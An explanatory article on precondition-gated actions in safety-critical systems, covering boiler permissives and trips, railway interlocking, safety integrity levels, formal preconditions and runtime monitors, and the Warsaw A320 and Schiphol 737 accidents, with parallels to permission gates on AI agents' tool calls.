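# Precondition-Gated Actions in Safety-Critical Systems: How Interlocks and Permissions Work, How They Fail, and What Carries Over to AI Agents

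## Permissives, interlocks and trips: the basic terms

A precondition-gated action is one that a machine or program carries out only if certain stated conditions, called *preconditions*, hold. A *gate* is any mechanism that lets a requested action proceed only if its preconditions hold. Chemical reactors, railways, hospital drug cabinets and payment software all use such actions. Engineers have the older, narrower terms *permissive*, *interlock* and *trip* for particular kinds of gate, and the start-up of a gas burner shows how they differ.

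A boiler's gas burner fires into a closed furnace. Gas may have leaked into the furnace while the burner was off, and a spark would then set off an explosion. The burner's controller therefore follows a fixed sequence. It starts a fan, checks with a sensor that air is moving, and runs the fan for a set time to clear any leftover gas, a step called the purge. Then it energizes an igniter, opens a small valve that feeds a pilot flame, and opens the main gas valve once a flame detector confirms that the pilot has lit. If the pilot does not light within a few seconds, the controller shuts off the gas, and after a limited number of tries it must go back to the purge.

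The US federal regulation *Oil-fired main boilers* (eCFR) sets numerical limits for lighting ships' boilers, which burn oil but light in much the same order. Airflow must be at least 25 percent of the full-load flow before the purge begins. The purge must then change the air at least five times and last at least 15 seconds. An ignition attempt may last no longer than 15 seconds, and if the burner has an oil pilot, the main burner must not light until the pilot flame is confirmed.

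The finished purge is a *permissive*, a gate that acts only at the start of an action and so gives no protection if a condition fails later. Once the burner is alight, nothing checks the purge again. Makers of industrial controllers use the word similarly. Rockwell Automation's manual page *Process Permissives (PPERM)* describes an instruction that collects the conditions that allow equipment to energize.

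An *interlock* blocks an action, or a combination of states, while a condition is not met. On a boiler with several burners, the eCFR rule allows only one ignition attempt at a time. Burner B cannot start its attempt until burner A's has finished, at which point the block on B lifts automatically.

A *trip* automatically moves a running system to a predetermined state when a measurement crosses a limit, without anyone requesting it. If a burner's flame goes out, unburned fuel would keep flowing into the hot furnace, so the loss of the flame signal closes the fuel valves. On a ship, the valves must close within 4 seconds of detection.

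Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), draws a similar distinction in *Control systems*, its guidance for major chemical sites. It says that interlocks prevent an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard, while trips detect that a process has left its safe limits and bring it back. Interlocks are inherently self-resetting, but a trip should not reset itself unless the designer can justify it. A burner that relit itself after losing its flame, for example, could put a spark into a furnace full of unburnt gas. The US Defense Department's design criteria for boiler controls, *UFC 3-430-11* (2021), therefore call for shutoff valves that a person must reset by hand, and add an interlock on the reset that keeps the valves from operating until every limit control is back in its safe position.

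The terms describe how a condition or device is used, so the same hardware can serve as both a permissive and a trip. Airflow is a permissive condition before the purge, and losing that airflow triggers a fuel trip once the burner is running. Engineers also disagree on the names. *UFC 3-430-11* calls the function that closes the fuel valves when the flame dies a "Loss of Flame Interlock", while the eCFR rule makes it part of a safety trip control system. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) glossary entry *Interlock* gives five meanings. The first, a protective response to an out-of-limit condition, is what HSE would call a trip. Anyone reading a standard or an accident report therefore has to check what the device does.

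### The parts of a gate

A gate has five parts: a *request*, *measured conditions*, *decision logic*, an *enforcing device* and a *safe state*. The request might be an operator pressing "start" or a thermostat calling for heat. For a trip, the crossing of a limit takes the place of the request. The decision logic compares the measured conditions with the rule, and the enforcing device carries out the decision by physically holding the valve shut or cutting the power. The safe state is the state the system enters when the gate refuses or stops an action.

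Process engineers call the three parts in the middle the sensor, the logic solver and the final element. The names come from the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511, first published as IEC (2003). A companion guide, which India adopted as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), gives the example of closing a named valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 100 bar. The sensor is a pressure transmitter, the logic solver is a small computer or a set of relays, and the final element is the valve. HSE also counts the electricity and compressed air that these devices need as part of the safety system, because the function may not work without them.

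IEC defines the safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", so the designer has to work out what that state is for each function. For a fuel valve it is closed, but other equipment differs. A table in *46 CFR Part 62*, the US rules on automation aboard ships, has the burner valve fail closed, the valve that feeds water to the boiler fail open or stay where it is, and the ship's propulsion keep its current speed. IEC also notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while the process is under continuous control.

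Where a safe resting state exists, designers try to make breakdowns lead there too. *UFC 3-430-11* calls for electrical contacts that open when something is abnormal, so a cut wire shuts down the boiler just as an alarm would.

### Origins on the railway

Interlocking began as a mechanical craft. At a railway junction in the early nineteenth century, a signalman moved the signals and the points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another) separately, so he could clear a signal for a route the points were not set for. In 1856 the English engineer John Saxby patented an apparatus that worked points and signals together, and within a few years signal boxes had frames in which pulling one lever slid a notched bar that locked other levers in place. A signal lever would not move until the points were set for its route, and the points could not move while the signal showed clear.

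This is an interlock in the strict sense because it prevents the combination of a clear signal and wrongly set points, regardless of the order in which the signalman pulls the levers. In the frame itself, the same piece of iron serves as sensor, logic and enforcing device.

British railway companies fitted interlocking unevenly until an accident led to its becoming compulsory. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a gradient near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided it, the rear carriages ran away downhill into the train behind, and about 80 people died. That summer Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act, which empowered the Board of Trade to order three things on passenger lines: interlocking of points and signals, the block system (which keeps two trains out of the same stretch of track), and continuous brakes along the whole train. Interlocking became compulsory along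 with the other two measures, although it would not have prevented the Armagh collision, where the failures concerned brakes and the spacing of trains. IEC (2022) still lists railway signalling as a typical safety system in its overview of IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives.

### Keeping safety apart from control

A refinery or chemical plant usually has two automatic systems acting on the same pipes and vessels. The *basic process control system* continuously holds temperatures, levels and flows near their targets. The *safety instrumented system* is idle most of the time and acts when a limit is crossed. In 1993 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers still called it a "safety interlock system". According to the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, some members of an American standards committee felt that interlocks were only one of many kinds of safety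 control.

IEC 61511 keeps the control system and the safety system apart because a control fault is often the event the safety system has to protect against. If both systems rely on the same level sensor in a tank and it sticks at "half full", the control system will keep filling the tank and the safety system will not stop it, because it gets the same false reading. The standard's 2003 text therefore rules out sharing a device whose failure would both disrupt the control system and require the safety function to act, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. More generally, a control system that does not meet the standard must be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system.

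Boiler designers follow the same principle. If a programmable controller runs the boiler, *UFC 3-430-11* requires a second one for safety shutdown. But HSE points out that separate systems can still fail together if they share a power supply, cable route or maintenance staff, and asks designers to account for each.

The standard also limits how much a designer may rely on an ordinary control system. Under the IEC's 2003 text, the designer may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A designer who counts the system as a layer of protection must assume that it reduces risk by less than a factor of ten.

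### Safety integrity levels

A safety function needs a *safety integrity level*, or SIL, to claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk. For a function that acts only occasionally, the level expresses an average *probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that the function fails when the dangerous condition occurs. HSE sets the limit for "occasionally" at one demand a year. The levels run from 1 to 4, each ten times as strict as the one below it.

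| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. If there is no other protection, the frequency of accidents is the frequency of demands multiplied by that probability. IEC's 2022 overview gives an example in which a fatal event would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lowers that to about once in 800 years, but doesn't make the event any less deadly. Functions that must work continuously, or more often than once a year, are rated by dangerous failures per hour instead. That rate is between one in 100,000 and one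 in a million at SIL 1, and between one in 100 million and one in a billion at SIL 4.

For comparison, HSE assumes that a person responding to an alarm in a well-designed system fails about one time in 10, and at best one time in 100. SIL 4, the highest level, is rare in the process industry, and IEC advises engineers to avoid needing it, for instance by making the process itself safer.

The safety integrity level (SIL) depends on maintenance as well as on parts. A safety valve may sit still for years, so a fault that jams it stays hidden until somebody tests it. If a single device has hidden dangerous failures at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test it every T hours, engineers approximate its average probability of failure on demand as λT/2, because a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests. With λ at two in a million and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability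 is about 0.009, which falls in SIL 2. With a test every two years, it is about 0.018, which falls in SIL 1.

This arithmetic covers hardware that fails at random. It does not cover a wrong specification, a software error or a bad procedure, so a function can meet its SIL target on paper and still be the wrong function. IEC says these systematic failures are hard to treat statistically, and the standards try to control them through rules for design, review and modification. In an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, summarized in IEC's overview, the primary cause was in the specification in 44 percent of cases, and more than 60 percent of the failures were already in the system before it entered service. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and includes only cases that went wrong.

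### The same parts around an AI agent

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database or a machine controller. The model produces a *tool call*, a request to run a named tool with given arguments, and a surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result. Most gates for agents act at that handover. Suppose an agent told to free disk space issues a call to delete a folder. That call is the request. The measured conditions might be the name of the tool, the location of the folder and whether a person has approved the deletion. The decision logic compares these with a permission policy. The surrounding program is the enforcing device, provided that the agent has no other way to run the command. In the safe state, the folder stays in place and the model receives a refusal. In the terms used for the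 burner, this check is a permissive because it acts before the deletion begins and has no effect once it is under way. A time limit that stops any command still running after ten minutes would be a trip, and a lock that keeps a second agent from writing to a file while the first is using it would be an interlock.

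## What must be true for a gate to keep a system safe

A gate can work exactly as specified and still let an accident happen. Writing out the argument that connects the gate to the safety of the whole system helps reveal steps the gate does not guarantee. Computer scientists developed a notation for such arguments to prove programs correct, and it works equally well for physical devices such as water heaters.

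Suppose a hot-water tank has an electric heating element whose top is 20 cm above the tank floor. If the element is exposed to air, it overheats because it can't pass its heat to the water, and it may burn out or start a fire. The heater should therefore run only when the tank holds enough water to cover the element.

### Preconditions and guards

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) describes programs with a triple, P{Q}R, where P is the precondition, Q is the program, and R is the result, now called the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. For the heater, P could be "water covers the element", Q "heat for ten minutes", and R "the water is warmer and the element is intact".

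The triple does not specify what happens if P is false, and it does not guarantee that Q ever finishes. It also does not stop anyone from running Q when the tank is empty, because it only describes the program.

Hoare also gave a rule for joining programs. If "fill the tank" ends with water over the element, and heating is safe whenever water covers the element, then filling followed by heating is safe. The rule holds only if nothing else happens between the two steps. Hoare listed parallel execution among the things his rules did not yet cover, and a real tank can lose water between filling and heating because someone runs a bath or a pipe leaks.

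Dijkstra (1975) made the precondition part of the program in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. A guarded command is a condition, called the guard, followed by an arrow and some statements. The computer may carry out the statements only if the guard is true at the start. For the heater, the command would read "enough water → heat for ten minutes". The guard need not stay true afterwards, so a boiler engineer would call it a permissive.

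Dijkstra's method also gives a way to calculate how much water is enough. The *weakest precondition* of a program is the necessary and sufficient condition for it to finish with the desired result, whereas Hoare had asked only for a sufficient one. Suppose the household draws off at most 0.5 cm of water a minute, so a ten-minute run can lower the level L by up to 5 cm. The level must still be at least 20 cm at the end. The lowest possible final level is L − 5, so the weakest precondition is L − 5 ≥ 20, or L ≥ 25. The level only falls during the run, so an element that is under water at the end was under water throughout.

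A guard set at 20 cm would lead to a *false permit*, in which the gate allows an unsafe action. A run that starts at 22 cm could end at 17 cm, with the top 3 cm of the element in air. A guard set at 40 cm would lead to a *false block*, the refusal of a safe action, whenever the level was between 25 and 40 cm. The correct setting of 25 cm depends on how much water the household uses. If the owners add a second shower and draw off 1 cm a minute, the guard should be at 30 cm. The old setting would permit a run that ends at 15 cm, even though the heater itself has not changed.

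The guard also does not determine what happens when it is false. If every guard is false, one of Dijkstra's constructs aborts the program, while another ends and lets the rest of the program continue. Dijkstra pointed out that in an operating system the same situation is a deadlock, in which every process waits and none can proceed.

### Facts about the surroundings

The second shower matters because the owners care about the tank, while the controller works only with its own inputs and outputs. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built a theory of requirements on this difference in a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page gives their definitions. A *requirement* describes the world as the customer wants the machine to make it. *Domain knowledge* describes the world as it is regardless of the machine.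 A *specification* describes behavior that a programmer can implement directly.

The specification S and the domain knowledge K must together entail the requirement R, written S, K ⊢ R. In the heater example, suppose the controller now checks the water continuously, using a float that closes an electrical contact when it rises.

- R: The element never has power while any of it is in air.
- S: The controller's relay connects the power only while the float contact is closed.
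- K: The contact is closed only when water covers the element, and power can reach the element only through the relay.

To prove this, suppose the element has power. By K, the relay must have connected it. By S, the float contact is then closed, so by K again, water covers the element.

Now suppose that limescale jams the float in its raised position and the tank drains. The contact stays closed, the relay keeps the power on, and the element overheats in air. The controller has met its specification, and a technician who tests it on a bench will find nothing wrong. The system fails because a *context assumption* is false. A context assumption is a condition in the surroundings that the gate relies on but does not check.

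*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". A programmer can therefore write the heater's controller without studying limescale, but may also never notice that K is false, so someone who knows about tanks has to check K. A survey of the research, *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), also concludes that checking requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge.

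Hoare suggested a partial remedy for programs. Computers differ in what they do when a sum exceeds the largest number they can store: one may stop, another keep the largest number, and a third start again from zero. If the proof of a program relies on one of these behaviors, Hoare wanted the programmer to list it among the preconditions. Anyone who moves the program to another computer can then find the parts that need changing. A heater's manual could similarly state the water hardness and rate of use its designers assumed, though such lists help only with assumptions that somebody has noticed.

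### The five premises

The proof for the heater is too simple because it assumes that the relay acts instantly and that a dry element is the only danger. A fuller argument has to cover everything that can happen to a dangerous action. If the gate's logic and enforcing device work as specified, the gate may allow the action, the gate may refuse or stop it, or the action may happen without passing through the gate.

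An action the gate allows is safe if three premises hold. The signal must match the real condition (*measurement*), the condition must still hold when the action takes effect (*persistence*), and the listed conditions must be enough to make the action safe (*completeness*). If the gate refuses or stops the action, the resulting state must be safe (*safe refusal*). The action must also have no way around the gate (*coverage*). Together, the five premises deal with every case. Each is needed, because any one of them can fail while the other four hold and the controller works.

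In the jammed-float case, only the measurement fails, and the result is a false permit. A float stuck at the bottom would instead produce a false block, keeping the heater off even when the tank is full. There would then be no hot water, but that is dangerous only where going without heat is dangerous.

Persistence fails if the controller reads the level correctly at the start, never checks it again, and a pipe bursts five minutes into the run. The element then heats in air because the controller is relying on an old reading. Continuous checking shortens the time the condition has to last, but never to zero, because a relay takes a moment to open and the element is still hot just after it loses power.

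The list of conditions must also be complete. Suppose someone has blocked the tank's vent. Water covers the element throughout, and the float signals this correctly, but the water expands as it heats, has nowhere to go, and splits the tank. Every condition on the list was met, but the list did not require the vent to be open. AI researchers call the difficulty of listing everything an action depends on the *qualification problem*.

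Some households also rely on the heater to protect their pipes from frost. If the water level drops below the element on a freezing night, the controller correctly keeps the power off, but the water left in the pipes may freeze and burst them. The gate prevents one accident but does not keep the household safe, because leaving the heater off is also dangerous.

Coverage fails when an electrician responds to complaints about cold water by wiring a switch directly to the element. The float and the controller still work, but the element can now get power without them. In computer security, a gate that checks every access and that other programs cannot alter is called a *reference monitor*.

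Which premise a failure falls under depends partly on how one describes the case. The burst pipe could count as a failure of completeness if one argues that "no pipe will burst" belonged on the list of conditions. The division is still useful because the failures need different repairs. A better sensor would not help with a blocked vent, or a longer list of conditions with the electrician's switch.

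A failed premise can also leave a system unprotected far more often than hardware failures do. Suppose the gate's hardware fails on one demand in 1,000, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and someone leaves the electrician's switch on for one day in 50. If the two are independent, the heater is unprotected on about 2.1 percent of demands. Hardware ten times as reliable would lower that only to 2.0 percent.

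### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A gate that works by watching a system and stopping it cannot enforce some requirements, however good its sensors are. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel, a small trusted component of the kind that secure computers use, could also keep a system safe. Rushby concluded that it could guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", meaning harmful actions rather than failures to act. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, point out that engineers can then verify a small kernel instead of large amounts of application software.

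Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves a limit on what a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to break a policy. Such mechanisms include firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems. The proof starts from the information the monitor has.

1. The monitor has a record of only one run of the program, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own.
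2. It has no information about the future. It must therefore stop a run that has become unacceptable, even if later steps might have put things right.
3. It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A policy P that meets these conditions is a *safety property*, a rule that some bad thing never happens. If a run σ breaks P, there is a number i such that every run with the same first i steps, written σ[..i]τ for any continuation τ, also breaks P.

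Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. In the first, the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where the program may do anything except send a message. If it tries to send one, the monitor ends the run.

A rule that something good must eventually happen, called a *liveness property*, fails the test. If the rule is that the water eventually warms up, it is never definitely broken, because cold water may still warm up later. Stopping the heater would not help either. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does except serving that customer, but the seller can still stop without serving them.

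A monitor cannot precisely enforce limits on what a program's output reveals, because it observes only one run and those limits depend on more than one. If a payroll program prints the number 7, whether this reveals someone's salary depends on what the program would have printed if the salary had been different. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no printing after reading a salary, but this also blocks harmless printing.

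Schneider's model assumes several of the five premises. The monitor's input must match what the program does, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The rule about messages works only if its designers have found every way of sending one, including obscure ones deep inside the system. The model also makes refusal safe by definition, since a permitted run that stops early is still a permitted run. This suits a program, which takes no further steps once stopped, but stopping a heater can be unsafe because the house keeps cooling.

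Deadlines show the same difficulty. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because the 61st second of waiting is a definite bad thing. But a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because the seconds keep passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock or the failure of a component. Whether a policy is enforceable depends on which event would break it. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block the login. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because a clock tick would break that rule.

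The heater's gate can detect water escaping but cannot stop it. The gate can still keep the element from running dry by switching the element off early, provided its designers know how fast the water level can fall.

A monitor that can suppress a program's actions or insert its own can enforce more policies than one that can only halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors of this kind. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if those actions had taken effect, then release them once the whole series is acceptable. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

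A monitor can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record, without making the program write one. The monitor holds back every action until the record arrives. If it never arrives, no action takes effect, and doing nothing satisfies the rule.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that the technique works for rules they call *infinite renewal* properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and a computer can check each finite run. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points at which everything so far is acceptable. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, but not the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could obey that rule while always opening the next file before closing the last one, so that its files are never all closed at once.

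Holding actions back also requires that nothing outside the monitor's control depends on them in the meantime. A monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, and water does not warm up while the monitor holds back the command to heat it. In physical systems, being able to correct or insert actions is more useful. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies a restricted form of these monitors to networks of industrial controllers, where they correct or suppress wrong actions from controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. A monitor on the water heater could similarly open a filling valve when the level drops, but the tank would refill only if the supply pipe had water in it.

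## Signals that misreport the condition

The measurement premise fails when a gate's signal no longer matches the condition it represents, as with the heater's jammed float. The mismatch can go in either direction. At Warsaw in 1993, sensors on an Airbus indicated that it had not landed when it was already rolling along the runway. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a sensor on a Boeing indicated that it was touching down while it was still about 2,000 feet up.

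### Warsaw, 1993

After landing, an airliner slows down using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it opened fully in flight, so a gate on the Airbus A320 keeps both shut until the aircraft is on the ground.

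The gate has to infer "on the ground" from other things. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules that applied at the time:

- The spoilers open if weight has compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or if the wheels on both are turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots.
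- The reversers open only if weight has compressed both shock absorbers.
- The brakes work once the wheels on both gears reach 80 percent of a reference speed that a computer calculates. (In its account of the landing, the report gives 72 knots for the brakes too.)

Compressing one shock absorber required a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The pilots could not override the gate on the spoilers and reversers.

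Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt reached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 with 70 people aboard, as a storm front crossed the airport. Pilots who landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, on final approach, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal. The tower's wind report implied a headwind, but the aircraft had a tailwind well above its 10-knot limit.

The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind he expected, and the right main gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left gear did not register contact until 9 seconds later, at 1,525 m. In between, the nose wheel came down and the crew selected full reverse, but nothing happened. The pilot tried the brakes, which did not work either, and asked the other pilot to help. When the left shock absorber compressed, the spoilers and reversers opened, and the brakes took effect about 4 seconds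 after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

The gate followed its rules but still produced a false block, because both of its signals depended on how heavily the aircraft was pressing on the runway. Leyman (1996) estimated those forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. When the nose wheel touched, at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took about 12.6 tonnes. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have needed roughly 4 seconds to slow to about 143 knots, the speed at which both would compress.

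The wheel-speed signal should have covered this case, since a wheel can spin without much weight on it. But the runway had about 3 mm of standing water and the tyres were worn. Under such a light load they aquaplaned, sliding on the water without gripping, and the wheels did not reach the required speed.

Much else went wrong, so how much the gate contributed is a separate question. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had also affected what the crew did. Leyman built a model of the landing and removed one factor at a time.

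| Change to the landing | Calculated distance to a full stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind no more than 10 knots | 2,955 m |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 m |
| No delay to brakes and spoilers | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |

By these figures, eliminating either the delay or the excess speed would have kept the aircraft on the runway, and no other single change in the table would have. But the table holds everything else fixed, and the factors were linked. A slower aircraft would have had less lift, so its shock absorbers would have compressed sooner. Leyman calculated that at Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, with the wings level, there would have been no delay and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 m. If the tyres had gripped, the wheels would have spun up and released the spoilers, and the aircraft would have stopped in around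 2,350 m.

Some of the model's aerodynamic values are estimates from experience, but the model fits the recorded landing well. It predicts that the aircraft would have slowed to 70 knots at 2,828 m, and the measured figure was 2,830 m. Leyman, who had earlier connections with Airbus, stressed that the work was independent of the company, and concluded that it was "not profitable to try to isolate a single item" as the cause.

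According to Leyman, the braking logic worked at approach speeds up to 23 knots above normal. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left a margin of 3 knots in winds that might reach 30 knots. Compressed shock absorbers were therefore a reliable sign of landing only if the aircraft came in slowly enough. The gate did not check approach speed, so a slow enough approach was a context assumption, like the absence of limescale in the water tank.

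The later Airbus A330 and A340 needed only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground. Under that rule, braking at Warsaw would have begun as soon as the nose wheel touched. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus added logic to the A320 to shed part of the lift immediately on touchdown, so that the weight would settle on the wheels sooner.

### Amsterdam, 2009

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009 with 135 people aboard. On this aircraft an automatic system, the autothrottle, can move the thrust levers. Just before touchdown it pulls them back to idle, in a mode called "retard flare". The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) lists the four conditions for this mode:

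- The height from the radio altimeter, which times a radio signal's return from the ground, is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is controlling the aircraft's speed.
- The aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The right one was working, but the left one read −8 feet, which satisfied the height condition. The crew had already extended the flaps for landing, so only the altitude condition kept the mode off while the aircraft flew level at 2,000 feet. When the crew selected a steady rate of descent, all four conditions held and the thrust levers went to idle.

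The pilots had noticed a fault in the radio altimeter, but neither their manuals nor their training explained that the autothrottle depended on the left one. The loss of thrust did not look odd at first, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal descent path and it needed to slow down and lose height anyway. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was reading correctly, and kept the aircraft on that path by raising its nose as the speed fell.

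The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning, by which time the aircraft had stalled. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

As at Warsaw, the bad signal was only one cause of the crash. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land, but they continued, and nobody was watching the airspeed as it dropped. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) noted that crews had always recovered in earlier cases of the same fault.

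A simple check could have caught the faulty reading. A 737 standing on the ground gives a radio height between −2 and −6 feet, so −8 was impossible. But it was within the instrument's range, and the altimeter's computer labelled it "normal". This autothrottle did not compare the two altimeters' readings, and would have switched to the right-hand altimeter only if the left-hand one had labelled its own reading as faulty.

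The altimeters' self-checks were not reliable enough for deciding when to switch. Boeing estimated that 737s of this generation had 456 cases in 2008 in which one of the two altimeters gave a wrong height without warning. In another 2,075 cases, there was a warning or the altimeter did not work at all. By these figures, the self-checks missed nearly one fault in five. Recorders on the accident aircraft showed 148 wrong heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few of them. The left altimeter's computer passed its self-test after the crash.

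Boeing had reviewed two cases in 2004 in which the autothrottle went into landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. From 2006, new aircraft had software that allowed the mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had an autothrottle from a different manufacturer and could not use this software. The Dutch Safety Board's tests also showed that the comparison did not always prevent the error.

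The US Federal Aviation Administration took longer still. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2012) required airlines to check which software their flight control computers had. A second directive with the same title, FAA (2014), required them to replace the older autothrottle computers so that a single undetected wrong height reading could no longer trigger the landing mode. It covered 497 US aircraft and set a deadline of September 2017, more than eight years after the crash.

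### What extra sensors buy

Comparing two altimeters is a simple form of voting. How much voting helps depends on how often each sensor errs and in which direction. Suppose a gate relies on one sensor that falsely reads "safe" in 1 percent of unsafe cases (the false permit rate) and falsely reads "unsafe" in 2 percent of safe cases (the false block rate).

Now fit two sensors and require both to read "safe" before the gate permits anything. If their errors are independent, a false permit needs both to be wrong at once:

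0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is a hundredfold improvement. But either sensor can now block a safe action alone, so the false block rate nearly doubles:

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396

With three sensors and a rule that any two suffice, a single error in either direction no longer decides the outcome. A false permit requires exactly two of the three to be wrong, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

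3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The same sum with 0.02 in place of 0.01 gives a false block rate of about 0.0012. Adding the third sensor slightly weakens the protection against false permits but eliminates most of the false blocks.

This matters more when most requests are safe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are made when the condition is unsafe. One sensor would produce on average 1 false permit and 198 false blocks. Requiring two sensors to agree would produce 0.01 false permits but 392 false blocks, and requiring two out of three to agree would produce 0.03 and about 12. People who meet a false block several times a day have a strong reason to look for a way around the gate, so requiring both of two sensors to agree may be less safe in practice than its false permit rate suggests.

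The consequences of each error matter too. If the Boeing's altimeters disagree, the gate does not close the thrust levers automatically, but a pilot can close them by hand. The Airbus rule that both main gears must register also guards against a false permit, because one faulty switch cannot release the reversers in flight. But its false blocks came when the crew had a few hundred metres to spare and no override.

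All of these figures are valid only if the sensors fail independently, which sensors of the same make, in the same place and maintained by the same technician often don't. Engineers call failures with a shared cause *common-cause failures*, and the fraction of a sensor's failures that are common-cause the *beta factor*.

Suppose beta is 10 percent. Of the 0.01 probability that a sensor falsely reads "safe", 0.001 now comes from causes that affect every sensor together, and 0.009 from causes of its own. For two sensors that must agree, the false permit rate becomes approximately:

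0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the figure for independent sensors, and nearly all of it comes from the shared part.

| Sensors that must read "safe" | False permits, independent | False permits, 10% shared | False blocks, independent | False blocks, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0396 | 0.0376 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0030 |

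Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot push the false permit rate below 0.001, but halving the beta factor would lower the two-sensor rate to about 0.0006.

Few people have measured beta outside the nuclear industry. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of the Norwegian oil and gas industry, used about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six plants. Its beta values were higher than those in many of the data sources that engineers use, so a designer who takes beta from a handbook may overestimate the protection the sensors give.

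Designers often try to reduce shared failures by measuring the same condition in different ways. The A320's spoiler rule, for example, accepted a signal from either a shock absorber switch or a wheel-speed sensor. At Warsaw, both devices were working, but both gave the wrong indication because there was too little weight on the wheels. A table of component failures would not have revealed that link, because finding it requires asking what physical conditions both readings depend on.

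### When the signal is missing altogether

Voting can correct a sensor that errs some of the time, but it doesn't help if the gate's inputs are identical in a safe state and an unsafe one. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied this problem in language models that judge typed commands to industrial machines.

The main example is the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone reaching in. The same command is safe when the curtain is clear and unsafe when something is blocking a beam.

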